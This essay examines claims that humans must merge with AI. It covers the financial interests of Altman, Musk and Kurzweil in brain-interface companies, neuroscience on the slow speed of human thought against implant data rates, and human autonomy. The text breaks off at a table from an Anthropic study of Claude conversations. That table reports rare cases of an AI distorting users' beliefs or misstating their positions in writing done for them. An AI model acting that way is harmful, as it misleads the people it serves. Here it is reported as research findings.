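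The opening example in Becker's book doesn't fit the charge of self-interest well. *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026) recounts that the book begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality. Yudkowsky also campaigns to stop companies from building superhuman AI. His transhumanist hopes are at least as grand as Altman's, yet governments that took his advice would close down much of OpenAI's research. Critics can reply that the companies have adopted his hopes and ignored his warnings, which is roughly what we would expect if they were acting out of self-interest.

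### Three accusations that need different evidence

Critics often run together three separate claims about the people who promote merging:

1. They don't believe what they say. Showing this would take private statements or conduct that contradict their public ones.
2. They believe it, but only because it suits their interests. Evidence for this would have to show that their views follow their investments, or that they err in the profitable direction more often than people with nothing to gain.
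3. Whatever they believe, the talk helps their companies. It might do so by making adoption seem fated, by advertising a remedy for a danger the same companies create, or by drawing attention away from present harms. This claim is about the effect on customers, investors and lawmakers, so the speakers' sincerity is irrelevant to it.

All three depend on the speakers having something to gain, and on that point there are good records.

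### The financial record

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced its first funding round on January 15, 2026. It raised $252 million to build devices that connect brains to computers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI was one of the investors. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), it lists Altman among the founders "in a personal capacity" and promises to collaborate with Merge Labs on AI models for the new company's research. The phrase formally separates his two roles, but he still runs a company that invested in one he co-founded.

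Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, calls OpenAI's investment "circular" and cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI contributed more than any other investor. OpenAI did not say how much it invested, and The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* describes the exact amount as unknown.

Reports conflict on whether Altman invested his own money in Merge Labs. The *Financial Times* broke the story in August 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), the newspaper reported that Altman was on the founding team but would not invest. Notebookcheck's *Sam Altman is planning on investing in Neuralink’s rival, reports say* says the newspaper reported that he was in talks to back the company financially.

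The difference matters less than it seems, because founders commonly receive shares without paying for them. At the $850 million valuation that TechInformed attributes to Bloomberg and TechCrunch, a 1% stake in Merge Labs would be worth $8.5 million on paper. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much of Merge Labs Altman owns.

Altman's other investments have already drawn scrutiny from Congress. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him in May about potential conflicts of interest, citing reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company. He had put $375 million into Helion in 2021, and the proposed deal would have raised its valuation more than sixfold, to about $35 billion. The committee asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and a briefing on the audit committee that reviews such cases.

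The letter does not mention Merge Labs, but the same concern applies, since OpenAI's money can raise the value of a company that its chief executive helped found. The deal looks somewhat better because OpenAI disclosed Altman's role, and because Bain Capital and the games billionaire Gabe Newell also took part, so OpenAI was not the only investor to accept the price. In 2023, Altman said his general approach to conflicts of interest was to avoid anything that was directly an issue (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's investment in his own startup does not seem to fit that approach.

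Musk's company is much larger. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $1.24 billion raised by Neuralink in five rounds since 2017, more than a quarter of the $4.32 billion it records for 31 companies. Estimates of what Neuralink is worth have risen far faster than the money it has taken in:

| When | Estimated value of Neuralink | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $5 billion | Private share trades |
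| Mid-2025 | $9 billion, before the new money | A $650 million funding round |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About $56.6 billion | A trading platform's estimate from share prices |
| August 2026 | $42 billion | A press figure |

The 2026 figures deserve caution. The highest comes from Augment, a platform where investors trade shares in private companies, so Augment gains when those shares attract interest. Such estimates apply the price at which some shares changed hands to the whole company. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), the Chinese article that used the $42 billion figure, warned that some valuations in this industry come from private deals or estimates of this kind.

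Even the lower figure is high for a company at this stage. Fintool put the number of people with Neuralink's implant at a little over 20 in January 2026. The American Bazaar cites a 2025 report that Neuralink was aiming for $1 billion in revenue by 2031, so buyers at a valuation of $42 billion were paying 42 times that target. They evidently expect a much bigger business, though not necessarily one that sells implants to healthy people. Augment attributes the rise in the share price mainly to progress in clinical trials.

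Some investors have backed both sides of the rivalry between Altman and Musk. SiliconANGLE's *Neuralink raises $650M at reported $9B pre-money valuation* (2025) names Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's largest investors, among Neuralink's backers.

Kurzweil's commercial link to brain interfaces is newer and probably smaller. In September 2026 he became "product and vision advisor" to Subsense, which is developing an interface that uses nanoparticles instead of surgery. Subsense (2026) says he will explore how its technology could move beyond its first medical uses. The company also says it has not yet tested the technology in people. The announcement does not mention pay or shares. Kurzweil also works for Google, which has a far larger interest than Subsense does in how people feel about AI.

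The devices would also create a continuing business in software and data. In its announcement, OpenAI expects brain interfaces to need "AI operating systems" that can infer a person's intentions from weak, noisy signals. The supplier of that software could keep charging for it long after the device was sold. Recordings from existing users would help improve the software, so a company with many users would have an advantage over a newcomer.

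Altman's biggest interest, though, is OpenAI. He wrote in 2017 that close friendship with a chatbot counts as merging. If so, OpenAI is already selling a merge to hundreds of millions of people, while Merge Labs has no product on the market.

### Do they believe it?

The record mostly counts against the accusation of insincerity. Altman published *The Merge* more than seven years before Merge Labs was founded. Gizmodo traces the company's name to the essay, which suggests that the business came from the idea. He had also signed up to have his brain digitised, which he is unlikely to have done just to promote a business. In 2003, 23 years before he joined Subsense, Kurzweil told an audience that tiny robots in the brain would be "a significant improvement over the idea of surgically installed neural implants".

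The harshest critics largely treat the promoters' beliefs as sincere. Torres calls belief in a digital future "an orthodox religious view within Silicon Valley", and Rushkoff describes billionaires frightened enough to build bunkers. Torres does suspect Altman of misleading people in his May 2026 post about augmenting people, and thinks he wrote it to calm a public worried about layoffs. On that reading, Altman still believes in the merge but has become less candid about it.

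Private messages could test either suspicion. An internal document in which Altman dismissed merging as a story for investors would support the charge of insincerity. Torres would be supported by evidence that Altman was planning for uploading while telling the public that little would change. Litigation over OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit has already revealed some private dealings. The House letter mentions its disclosure that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, holds stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund.

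### Has the money shaped their views?

A promoter's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, but it is a good reason to seek a second opinion when readers can't check the claim themselves. Readers can judge Altman's argument that rival species come into conflict by its reasoning, whoever makes it. A founder's forecast of when healthy people will want implants is much harder to check, so the founder's interest in the answer should count for more.

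Defenders can also point to people who reached similar conclusions with less to gain. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers in 1960 without any such product to sell. He did have a career at stake, since two years later he took charge of a Pentagon office that funded research on interactive computing. His example shows that someone without a company can find close partnership with machines attractive, but it gives little support to the claim that people must merge with them to survive, because he never argued that. Vinge and Ball are better examples for the survival claim, though both were less confident than Altman or Musk.

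That difference in confidence is consistent with bias, as is the gap in 2017 between Musk's early date for healthy people using brain interfaces and Naam's much later one. But the optimism could also have come first, since people who expect a technology to arrive soon are more likely to start a company to build it. Musk was already calling for a "neural lace" in 2016, the year he founded Neuralink, so his belief may have led him to start the company.

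Comparing speakers' statements before and after they acquired a stake would help to separate the two explanations. The comparison would also need to include people without a stake, because progress in AI has moved almost everyone's forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker expects healthy people to buy implants in 2045, then buys shares in an implant company, and two years later says 2035. Over the same two years, independent researchers move their forecasts from 2050 to 2044. The speaker's forecast has moved by ten years, but six of those might have happened without the shares, so the stake might explain the other four. Even that would not be proof, because the speaker might have bought the shares after becoming more optimistic. A better case would be an engineer whose employer was bought by an implant company, because the engineer would not have chosen to acquire the stake.

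Nobody seems to have done this systematically for the promoters of merging, and their public statements are mixed evidence. Altman's became milder in the years before Merge Labs. In 2017 he presented a merge as humanity's best hope, but in June 2025, two months before the press reported on the new company, he described it as optional. A crude theory of bias would predict stronger claims over that period. But a voluntary, gradual merge is easier to sell than one people must accept to avoid being enslaved, so the change is also consistent with a commercial motive.

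Musk's other companies complicate the charge against him. In October 2026, after Neuralink's estimated value had risen several times over, he said that serving as a biological bootloader could be a success for humanity. This makes merging sound less necessary, so it seems unlikely to help promote Neuralink. But Musk also owns a large part of SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, xAI, and a future in which superintelligence spreads to the stars suits that business. A fair comparison would have to include all of a speaker's interests.

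Kurzweil's general view has changed so little that his post at Subsense can hardly explain it. But the post is a reason to give less weight to his new endorsement of the company's method, which he calls "particularly compelling".

Critics have financial interests too. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, asks readers to pay for a newsletter and to help fund a new institute that would oppose these ideologies. Becker and Rushkoff sell books. These sums are tiny compared with Neuralink's, and the critics do not control technology that others may have to live with. But anyone who rejects Altman's argument because of his finances should be ready to apply the same rule to Torres.

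The documents establish that Altman and Musk have large interests in what they promote, but not that those interests changed what either man believes. Disclosing how much of Merge Labs Altman owns and when he first planned to start it would do the most to reduce this uncertainty.

### What the talk does for their companies

The accusation that the talk benefits the companies has the best support, though some parts of it are better supported than others.

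The charge is clearest when the people offering the remedy also help create the danger. Altman wrote that superhuman AI would probably make it necessary for humanity to merge with it. He now runs a company that is trying to build such AI and has co-founded another that wants to link it to the brain. Musk is in the same position with xAI and Neuralink. Both men have a conflict of interest, because making AI less dangerous would weaken the case for the brain interfaces their companies want to sell.

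Altman would presumably answer that somebody will build superhuman AI whatever OpenAI does, and that people will then need the filters. This is a fair defence if the prediction is true, but OpenAI's own work helps to make it true. Selling the filters also gives him a reason to prefer them to slower AI development, even if he sincerely wants both.

There is less evidence that the companies use fear of AI to sell implants. OpenAI's announcement about Merge Labs promises a "human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI" and does not warn that people must merge to survive. Neuralink's public message in 2025 was mostly medical. Singh, in *Neuralink raises $1bn in latest funding as clinical trials begin*, quotes the company as saying that its new funding would help restore independence to people "with unmet medical needs". The founders make the frightening version of the case in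 essays and interviews, which investors can read, rather than in the companies' announcements.

Talk that makes adoption seem inevitable is easier to find. At the TED 2026 conference, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told audience members that a colleague would get a brain chip before they did, and that they would hold out for a while, as they had with smartphones. "But eventually, you won't," he said, according to an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. Torres quotes Kurzweil as saying that those who refuse to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Bloomberg Law reports that investors and entrepreneurs expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

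Such predictions could help sales. If people believe everyone else will get an implant, investors will want shares early, customers won't want to be last, and lawmakers may see little point in resisting. But the same predictions can provoke opposition, as Torres's call for boycotts and regulation shows. To test which effect is larger, researchers could tell some people that brain chips are inevitable, give others a neutral description of the same device, and ask both groups whether they would want one and how strictly governments should regulate it.

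Subsense is a small, well-documented example of a company using a vision to promote itself. In its announcement, it quotes Kurzweil's predictions from 2003 and 2014 and presents its work as a step towards them, while admitting that its immediate work is "considerably earlier and more focused". Kurzweil is famous, and although he plainly meant his forecast about the 2030s, it also brings attention to a company that has not yet tested its product in people.

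The companies' best reply is that the money also pays for treatments. The strongest example is Science Corporation, founded by Neuralink's former president Max Hodak. Its PRIMA implant helps people with age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, recover some vision. Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026) reports that the implant is approved and available in Germany, and that the company is also testing it on a second disease that causes blindness. That article and Dina's *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m* (2026) both report that the $400 million the company raised in November 2026 is meant to bring PRIMA to the United States. Someone who can read again because of that investment benefits from it whatever else its backers hoped for.

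Still, PRIMA shows that a company can raise a lot of money by offering a treatment. Science's valuation was $1.5 billion in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026), and had more than doubled by November, after evidence that the implant could help patients. The company also wants to build more advanced brain devices, and some of its investors may have invested partly for that reason. But its success makes it harder to argue that treatments for patients depend on billionaires talking about merging with AI.

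The claim that this talk draws attention from present harms has the weakest support. It assumes that people who worry about the distant future will worry less about today. The best available test of a similar idea is a 2025 paper in *PNAS* by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation.

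A cheerful promise of a merge might distract people more than a headline about catastrophe does, and lawmakers, who have limited time for hearings, might respond differently from people filling in a survey. A more direct test would be to measure how committees and newspapers divided their attention before and after prominent statements about merging. Torres's essay is a small piece of evidence against the charge of distraction. It starts from Altman's remarks about merging, but most of it is about students who no longer write their own essays, lonely teenagers who confide in chatbots, and workers who may lose their jobs.

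## Can a brain interface keep people level with AI?

Musk argues for brain implants partly because he thinks that people exchange information with computers too slowly to keep up with AI, and that a direct connection to the brain would fix this. "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow," he has said. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote the remark as an example of what they call "the Musk illusion". The Taipei Times (2024) quotes a shorter version of his reasoning: "If you can't beat them, join 'em."

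The argument assumes that the body is the bottleneck. On this view, people think faster than they can type or speak, and their brains could use more information than their eyes and ears deliver. An implant connected to enough neurons would bypass both limits. But if thoughts themselves form slowly, a faster way to transmit them would make little difference.

### How implants read the brain

Neuralink's N1 implant has electrodes along 64 wires, each thinner than a human hair, according to *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026). The electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal to one another.

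Software then has to work out what the spikes mean. The user imagines moving a cursor in different directions while the software records how often each neuron fires. Suppose one neuron fires 30 times a second when she means to go right and 10 times a second when she means to go left. That neuron alone would be unreliable, because its firing also varies for other reasons. The software can combine signals from many neurons to continually estimate the direction and speed she intends. She watches the cursor and corrects it as she would with a mouse.

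Typing and speech work in a similar way. Neuralink users with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, type by imagining finger movements, which the software matches to keys. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* reports this using company information from January 2026. For speech, surgeons place the electrodes in a brain area that controls talking, and the software decodes the words a person is trying to say. 虎嗅网's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026) describes a University of California implant that decoded a paralysed patient's speech at 78 words a minute and used it to drive an animated avatar.

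Each of these implants usually covers only one area of the brain, as Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains. Electrodes work best right beside the neurons, but pushing them deeper can damage tissue, and scarring weakens the signals over time. The software mostly decodes movements the person is attempting or imagining, and no implant reads thoughts in general.

Musk's argument also requires sending information into the brain, and there has been less progress on that. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which touch signals sent into the cortex improved a user's control of a robotic arm. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that every patient with a retinal implant was still legally blind, though Science Corporation's PRIMA implant has since helped some people recover part of their vision. Neuralink said in January 2026 that it was ready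 to test Blindsight, an implant that stimulates the visual cortex, once regulators agreed. The company expects users to see something like early Atari graphics at first. All these devices aim to restore a sense or a movement, not to deliver knowledge.

### Routes that avoid cutting into the brain

Synchron's Stentrode sits inside a blood vessel, so surgeons can place it without opening the skull. The vessel wall separates the electrodes from the neurons, which weakens the signal. Paradromics, a rival that makes implants for the cortex, claims in *Think Fast* that its own device is 100 to 200 times faster than Synchron's reported performance. That would put Synchron at one or two bits per second, though a competitor's comparison deserves some caution.

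Merge Labs, the company Altman co-founded, plans to use ultrasound. Today's electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain and detect only the activity around them. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres and pick out details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of cortex that size still holds dozens of neurons, so Merge also wants to add proteins to the neurons to make their activity easier to detect.

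The company hasn't said how it would deliver the proteins. Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, but no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. An early device might rest on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might sit outside the head. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years. As of September 2026, Subsense had not tested its nanoparticles in people.

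Neuralink and Synchron have both implanted their devices in people. Forlini counts about 26 Neuralink users in November 2026, up from seven a year or so earlier, and 15 Synchron users. Neuralink's users all have severe disabilities. Of the first seven, four had spinal cord injuries and three had ALS, according to Neurotech Reports (2025). An older company, Blackrock Neurotech, had implanted far more people by then, according to the same source. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* describes a study for people with paralysis in which another seven people received Neuralink implants at a London hospital between October and December 2025.

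No brain implant of this kind is on the American market. Chad Bouton, who runs the neurotechnology company Neuvotion, told Forlini that regulators might clear one in the next three or four years. The trials so far show what an implant can do for people who cannot use their hands or voice, but offer no direct evidence that it would make a healthy person faster.

### What the published rates measure

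An information rate is the amount of information that passes through a channel in a given time. One bit is enough to identify one of two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,024.

Two devices that need no surgery are useful for comparison. In *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), 15 people wore scalp electrodes and selected targets on a screen by looking at them. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people did the same pointing tasks with the Brainfingers device and with an ordinary mouse. The table converts words per minute into bits by Zheng and Meister's method, which counts five characters per word and one bit per character.

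| Task | Who did it | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor with a Neuralink implant | People with paralysis | Above 10 for the fastest |
| Typing with a Neuralink implant | People with ALS | About 3.3 (40 words a minute) |
| Decoding attempted speech | A University of California patient | About 6.5 (78 words a minute) |
| Choosing targets by looking, with scalp electrodes | 15 people | 9.8 for the fastest |
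| Pointing with Brainfingers | Volunteers | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Pointing with a mouse | The same volunteers | 4.8 to 6.4 |
| Identifying tones from activity in the auditory cortex | Sheep with a Paradromics implant | Above 200 |

Neuralink estimates that people with working hands control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second. Its fastest users now do about as well, and one participant passed 10 within his first week. This is a remarkable result for someone with paralysis, but it is roughly what a healthy person can already do.

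The figures also depend heavily on the test. Mouse users scored much lower in the Brainfingers study than in Neuralink's account. Cursor tests normally treat every target as equally likely, but letters in English text are easy to predict, so typing gives a much lower figure. Neuralink hopes to reach 140 words a minute in its speech trial, which would be about 12 bits per second. In the scalp-electrode study, users came close to the rates of the best implants without needing surgery, but they could choose only from what was on the screen. The researchers also calculated a theoretical rate of 61 bits per second by leaving out the time users spent moving their eyes between targets.

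Paradromics' figure is the most likely to mislead. Its researchers played sequences of tones to sheep and used software to identify each tone from neural activity in the auditory cortex. The implant carried more than 200 bits per second with a 56-millisecond delay, and more than 100 with an 11-millisecond delay. The company made these measurements more than ten months after implanting the device, which is good evidence that the hardware can keep working. To produce text, the researchers assigned five tones to each letter, played them to the sheep and turned the decoded tones back into letters.

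The researchers supplied the message, and the implant recovered it from a part of the sheep's brain that handles sound. Paradromics itself presents the benchmark as an engineering test that cannot replace trials in users. The benchmark shows that an implant can carry information out of a sensory area very quickly, but it doesn't measure how quickly a person could think of something to send.

### Why people seem to run at ten bits per second

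Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister tried to find out how fast people can turn information into action, without running new experiments. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng didn't believe the first results and searched a century of research for exceptions.

Their clearest example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry five or six bits. But a reader can often guess the next letter of an English sentence, and on average each character carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore

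2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

How hard a typist hits a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Slow fingers could explain this result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information before acting on it. In one competition, Tommy Cherry studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds, then put on a blindfold and solved it in about seven more. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The five-minute record for memorising strings of ones and zeros is equivalent to about 5 bits per second.

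Older laboratory work supports the same conclusion. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick asked people to respond to one of several lamps. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains that their reaction times rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices, which implies that they gained information at a constant rate. Zheng and Meister put that rate at about 5 bits per second.

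Ten bits per second is a rough figure, and some of Zheng and Meister's estimates are well above it. They list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising an object. They think the speech figure is too high because a listener could have predicted much of what it counts. But even 50 bits per second would be very slow for a computer, and Musk's argument depends on a hidden capacity many times larger.

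Because the senses and individual neurons seem too fast to explain the limit, Zheng and Meister place it in the later stages of processing, where the brain combines perceptions with memories and goals to decide what to do. The colour-sensing cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10, the same rate as a person's entire behaviour. The later stages appear to handle one thing at a time. People who face two tasks at once delay the second, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all together would be a huge advantage.

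If this is right, Musk has misread the common feeling of having many thoughts waiting to come out at once. People feel this because they could think any of about a thousand things in the next second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* doesn't identify what limits the speed of human thought. It estimates that the human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, has enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies, and it finds no convincing account of why this region can't run several trains of thought at once. This leaves some hope for Musk, since engineers might one day remove the limit if they understood its cause. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, is doubtful. He told Scientific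 American in *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

### Replies to the ten-bit estimate

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Standing, walking and recovering from a stumble all require fast signals that people never notice, and counting them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times (2024). But he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Since giving instructions to an AI and understanding its answers are conscious tasks, his objection does little to support Musk's argument.

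Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, has an interest in fast implants, which makes his concessions more telling. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he largely accepts a range of 10 to 50 bits per second for the speed of human thought. He suggests that if the estimate is right, the part of a person most in need of replacement may be "our thinking".

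Angle still thinks implants should record far more than 50 bits per second. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate with only a few characters, and an implant may likewise have to record a lot of brain activity to recover one simple intention. He is surely right about this, and it explains why adding electrodes can make a cursor faster and more accurate without making its user think any faster.

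Angle also argues that people want more from an implant than completed tasks. Telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing, and a spoken description of the Grand Canyon is a poor substitute for seeing it. This is a strong reason to build rich interfaces for people who have lost their sight or the use of their limbs. It has little to do with keeping up with AI, because AI can do a task without enjoying it.

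Angle's article and Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* draw opposing conclusions from the same calculation. Angle takes 14 groups of joints, gives each one ten possible positions, and samples them ten times a second. Ten positions carry about 3.3 bits, so describing the body's posture takes 14 × 3.3 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. He uses this to show that the body can do more than the mind can direct, while the Paradromics article uses it to argue that the brain must work faster than 10 bits per second. Angle's reading is better because the calculation treats every posture as equally likely at every moment, which is like counting the keys on a keyboard and ignoring how predictable English is.

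Jiang, a biomedical engineer with no declared financial interest, is more open to Musk's view. Every estimate so far comes from people using ordinary bodies and tools. Their brains might carry plans or meanings faster than any experiment has yet measured. Jiang thinks researchers should treat this as an open question, but expects the benefits of extra capacity to shrink as interfaces improve.

One reason is that people have to decide which of their thoughts to express. A speech implant might detect several words that a person is considering, or one they have decided not to say. Software can save real time by predicting the intended word, but the person still needs time to recognise the word as theirs and approve it. Angle told Forlini that future implants could detect that someone is hungry, work out what they want and perhaps order it through a delivery app. If the person had to confirm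 the order, much of the time saved would be lost.

Transferring skills is another obstacle. Copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner would not make the beginner a pianist, because the pattern would have to match the beginner's own hands, muscles and senses. Jiang allows that stimulation could speed up practice, and leaves open whether an implant could ever write facts directly into memory. Nobody has shown how to do that, but it would make the case for Musk's plan much stronger, since learning facts takes people years.

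### How much time a faster link would save

At one bit per character, a 6,000-bit message is about 1,200 words of English. Sending it takes 10 minutes at 10 bits per second, 2.5 minutes at 40, and 30 seconds at 200. But a person composing the message while sending it at 200 bits per second would have to think of 40 words every second. If the text already exists, an ordinary computer can send it almost instantly.

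Most work also involves more than sending and receiving. Suppose communication takes up a fraction f of a task, and an interface makes that part s times faster. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Even if communication took no time, the factor could not exceed 1/(1 − f). Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. For example, a lawyer might spend 100 minutes on a contract, 90 of them thinking and 10 held up by typing and other communication. Here f is 0.1, so a perfect interface would cut the job to 90 minutes and make her 1.11 times as fast.

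The same formula explains why implants help some patients so much. Before his operation, Noland Arbaugh used a computer by tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth, as Vance describes. For someone in that position, communication may take up most of the time a task requires. If f is 0.9, a perfect interface makes the person ten times as fast.

Musk's supporters could answer that AI will raise f for everyone, because when AI does the drafting and the calculations, a person's remaining work is mostly giving instructions and reading results. This is a good point, and the lawyer's 0.1 already looks too low for people who work this way. But f should include only the time that a better connection could remove, and a better connection would not help someone who reads an AI's report slowly because the argument is difficult.

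*Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective by a neuroscientist who supports Neuralink's medical work, reaches much the same conclusion. It calls a telepathic link to machines "rather useless" because biology would limit the user whatever the medium. That goes too far, since a silent, hands-free link could be convenient. But the essay seems right that an implant that only carries messages would do little to help people keep pace with AI.

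### The slow half of a hybrid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a broader objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that sending more data into the brain would do little to make people think or learn faster unless the neural machinery that interprets the data also improved. Because that machinery makes up most of the brain, a device that could do its job would amount to artificial general intelligence, and nobody would need to have it surgically implanted. In June 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon made the related objection that the brain would be the slow part of any hybrid.

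Bostrom's argument also applies to more ambitious plans than Musk's. Blania told Core Memory that he wants an interface to help people be more creative and "understand things better". Kurzweil hopes to add layers of artificial cortex. Such a device might escape the ten-bit limit by doing some of the thinking itself. But then the speed would come from the artificial part, which could presumably work faster without waiting for the biological part.

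The gap between AI and people with brain implants is already wide. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI now does original work in mathematics, as OpenAI's papers of October 2026 showed. Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. The best implants let a few people with paralysis control a cursor as fast as someone using a computer mouse. Musk announced in January that Neuralink's next device would have three times the capability, but tripling an implant's capacity wouldn't make its user decide three times as fast.

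Zheng and Meister expect machines to take over more of the activities that people have designed around their own pace. Roads, for instance, suit drivers who process 10 bits per second. Once the last human driver retires, engineers could redesign roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second, and Zheng and Meister say people should then stay off them.

A person can slow down a team that includes an AI. Suppose the AI works on a project for ten minutes, and a person then spends ten minutes reading the result and deciding what comes next. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, each round drops from 20 minutes to 10.1, and nearly all of that is the person's time. An implant that saved the person one minute would cut the round to 9.1 minutes, while a competitor using the same AI without a person would finish a round in six seconds.

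The best reply is that people don't need to take part in every round. They could set the goals and check the results, which is roughly the division of labour Licklider proposed in 1960. If the person in the example stepped in once every hundred rounds, the hundred rounds would take 20 minutes instead of the competitor's ten. If the person stepped in once every thousand rounds, the team would be only 10 percent slower. A team like that could compete, especially if the person's judgement prevented a serious mistake.

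Setting goals is easier than checking the results, because a few words can start a great deal of work. Suppose the AI writes 100,000 words over those hundred rounds. Even at 45 characters a second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range for reading, a person would need about three hours to read them all. In ten minutes she could read about 5 percent, so she would have to choose a sample, trust a summary or use another program to check the text.

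How well this works depends on the task. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, so the mathematician only has to check that the theorem matches what she meant. No program can settle in the same way whether a new hospital policy is fair to patients, so someone has to understand the policy and think about it. A faster connection would not shorten that work by much.

The reply describes a believable role for people alongside faster machines, but it is a poor argument for implants. People who make fewer decisions need to send less information, and they can already send it by voice or keyboard.

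## Would people keep control of their own choices?

In 2017, Altman cited people's loss of control as evidence that the merge had begun. "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when," he wrote, adding that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms himself. In a footnote, he predicted that "attention hacking" would be "the sugar epidemic of this generation". He wrote that he could still remember having an attention span, but his friends' young children didn't know it was something to miss. He was also angry and unhappy more often but did less about it, chasing likes and outrage instead.

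This is an odd way to introduce something Altman later calls humanity's best hope. A defender can say that he wanted a successful merge, and that phones are an example of an unsuccessful one. But Altman never explains how the later stages would give back the control people lost in the first.

Alex Hudson replied in 2017 that no merge had begun. People measure rooms with lasers and trust calculators to do sums that many adults could not do by hand, but Hudson saw this as ordinary tool use. Crows also use tools, so tool use alone does not show that a merge has started. Hudson would have been more impressed by technical progress made without human involvement, such as software that discovered new materials. AI has since made progress of that kind, including the mathematical results OpenAI published in October 2026. However, such progress is better evidence that people are being left out than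 that they are merging with machines.

Hudson is right that relying on a tool is different from being controlled by it, and Altman is right that something had gone wrong in his relationship with his phone. To tell reliance from control, we need an account of autonomy, which is a person's ability to form, examine and act on their own aims. Autonomy requires that people can examine what they want, learn how they came to want it, and still endorse it. They also need real options and must be able to leave an arrangement without unbearable loss. Autonomy can't require freedom from all influence, since parents, friends and advertisers influence everyone.

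A calculator passes this test easily. Altman's phone did not, because he kept scrolling while wishing he didn't want to. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's well-known example of this conflict is an addict who craves a drug and wishes the craving would stop. Altman could still withdraw, though, since he reports that he made "a real effort" to fight the habit. "Control" was an exaggeration in his case, but it might not be for someone with less willpower or a job that depends on the phone.

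AI could weaken autonomy by shaping what people believe and want, by leaving them unable to manage without it, or by gaining direct access to their brains.

### What people let a chatbot decide

The best evidence on influence comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest.

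| What goes wrong | In the forest example | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs become inaccurate | The person comes to think that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland | 0.048% |
| Value judgements stop being the person's own | The AI subtly presses the person to put economic needs first | None found |
| Actions stop matching values | The person has an AI write a public comment, and it misstates their position | 0.018% |

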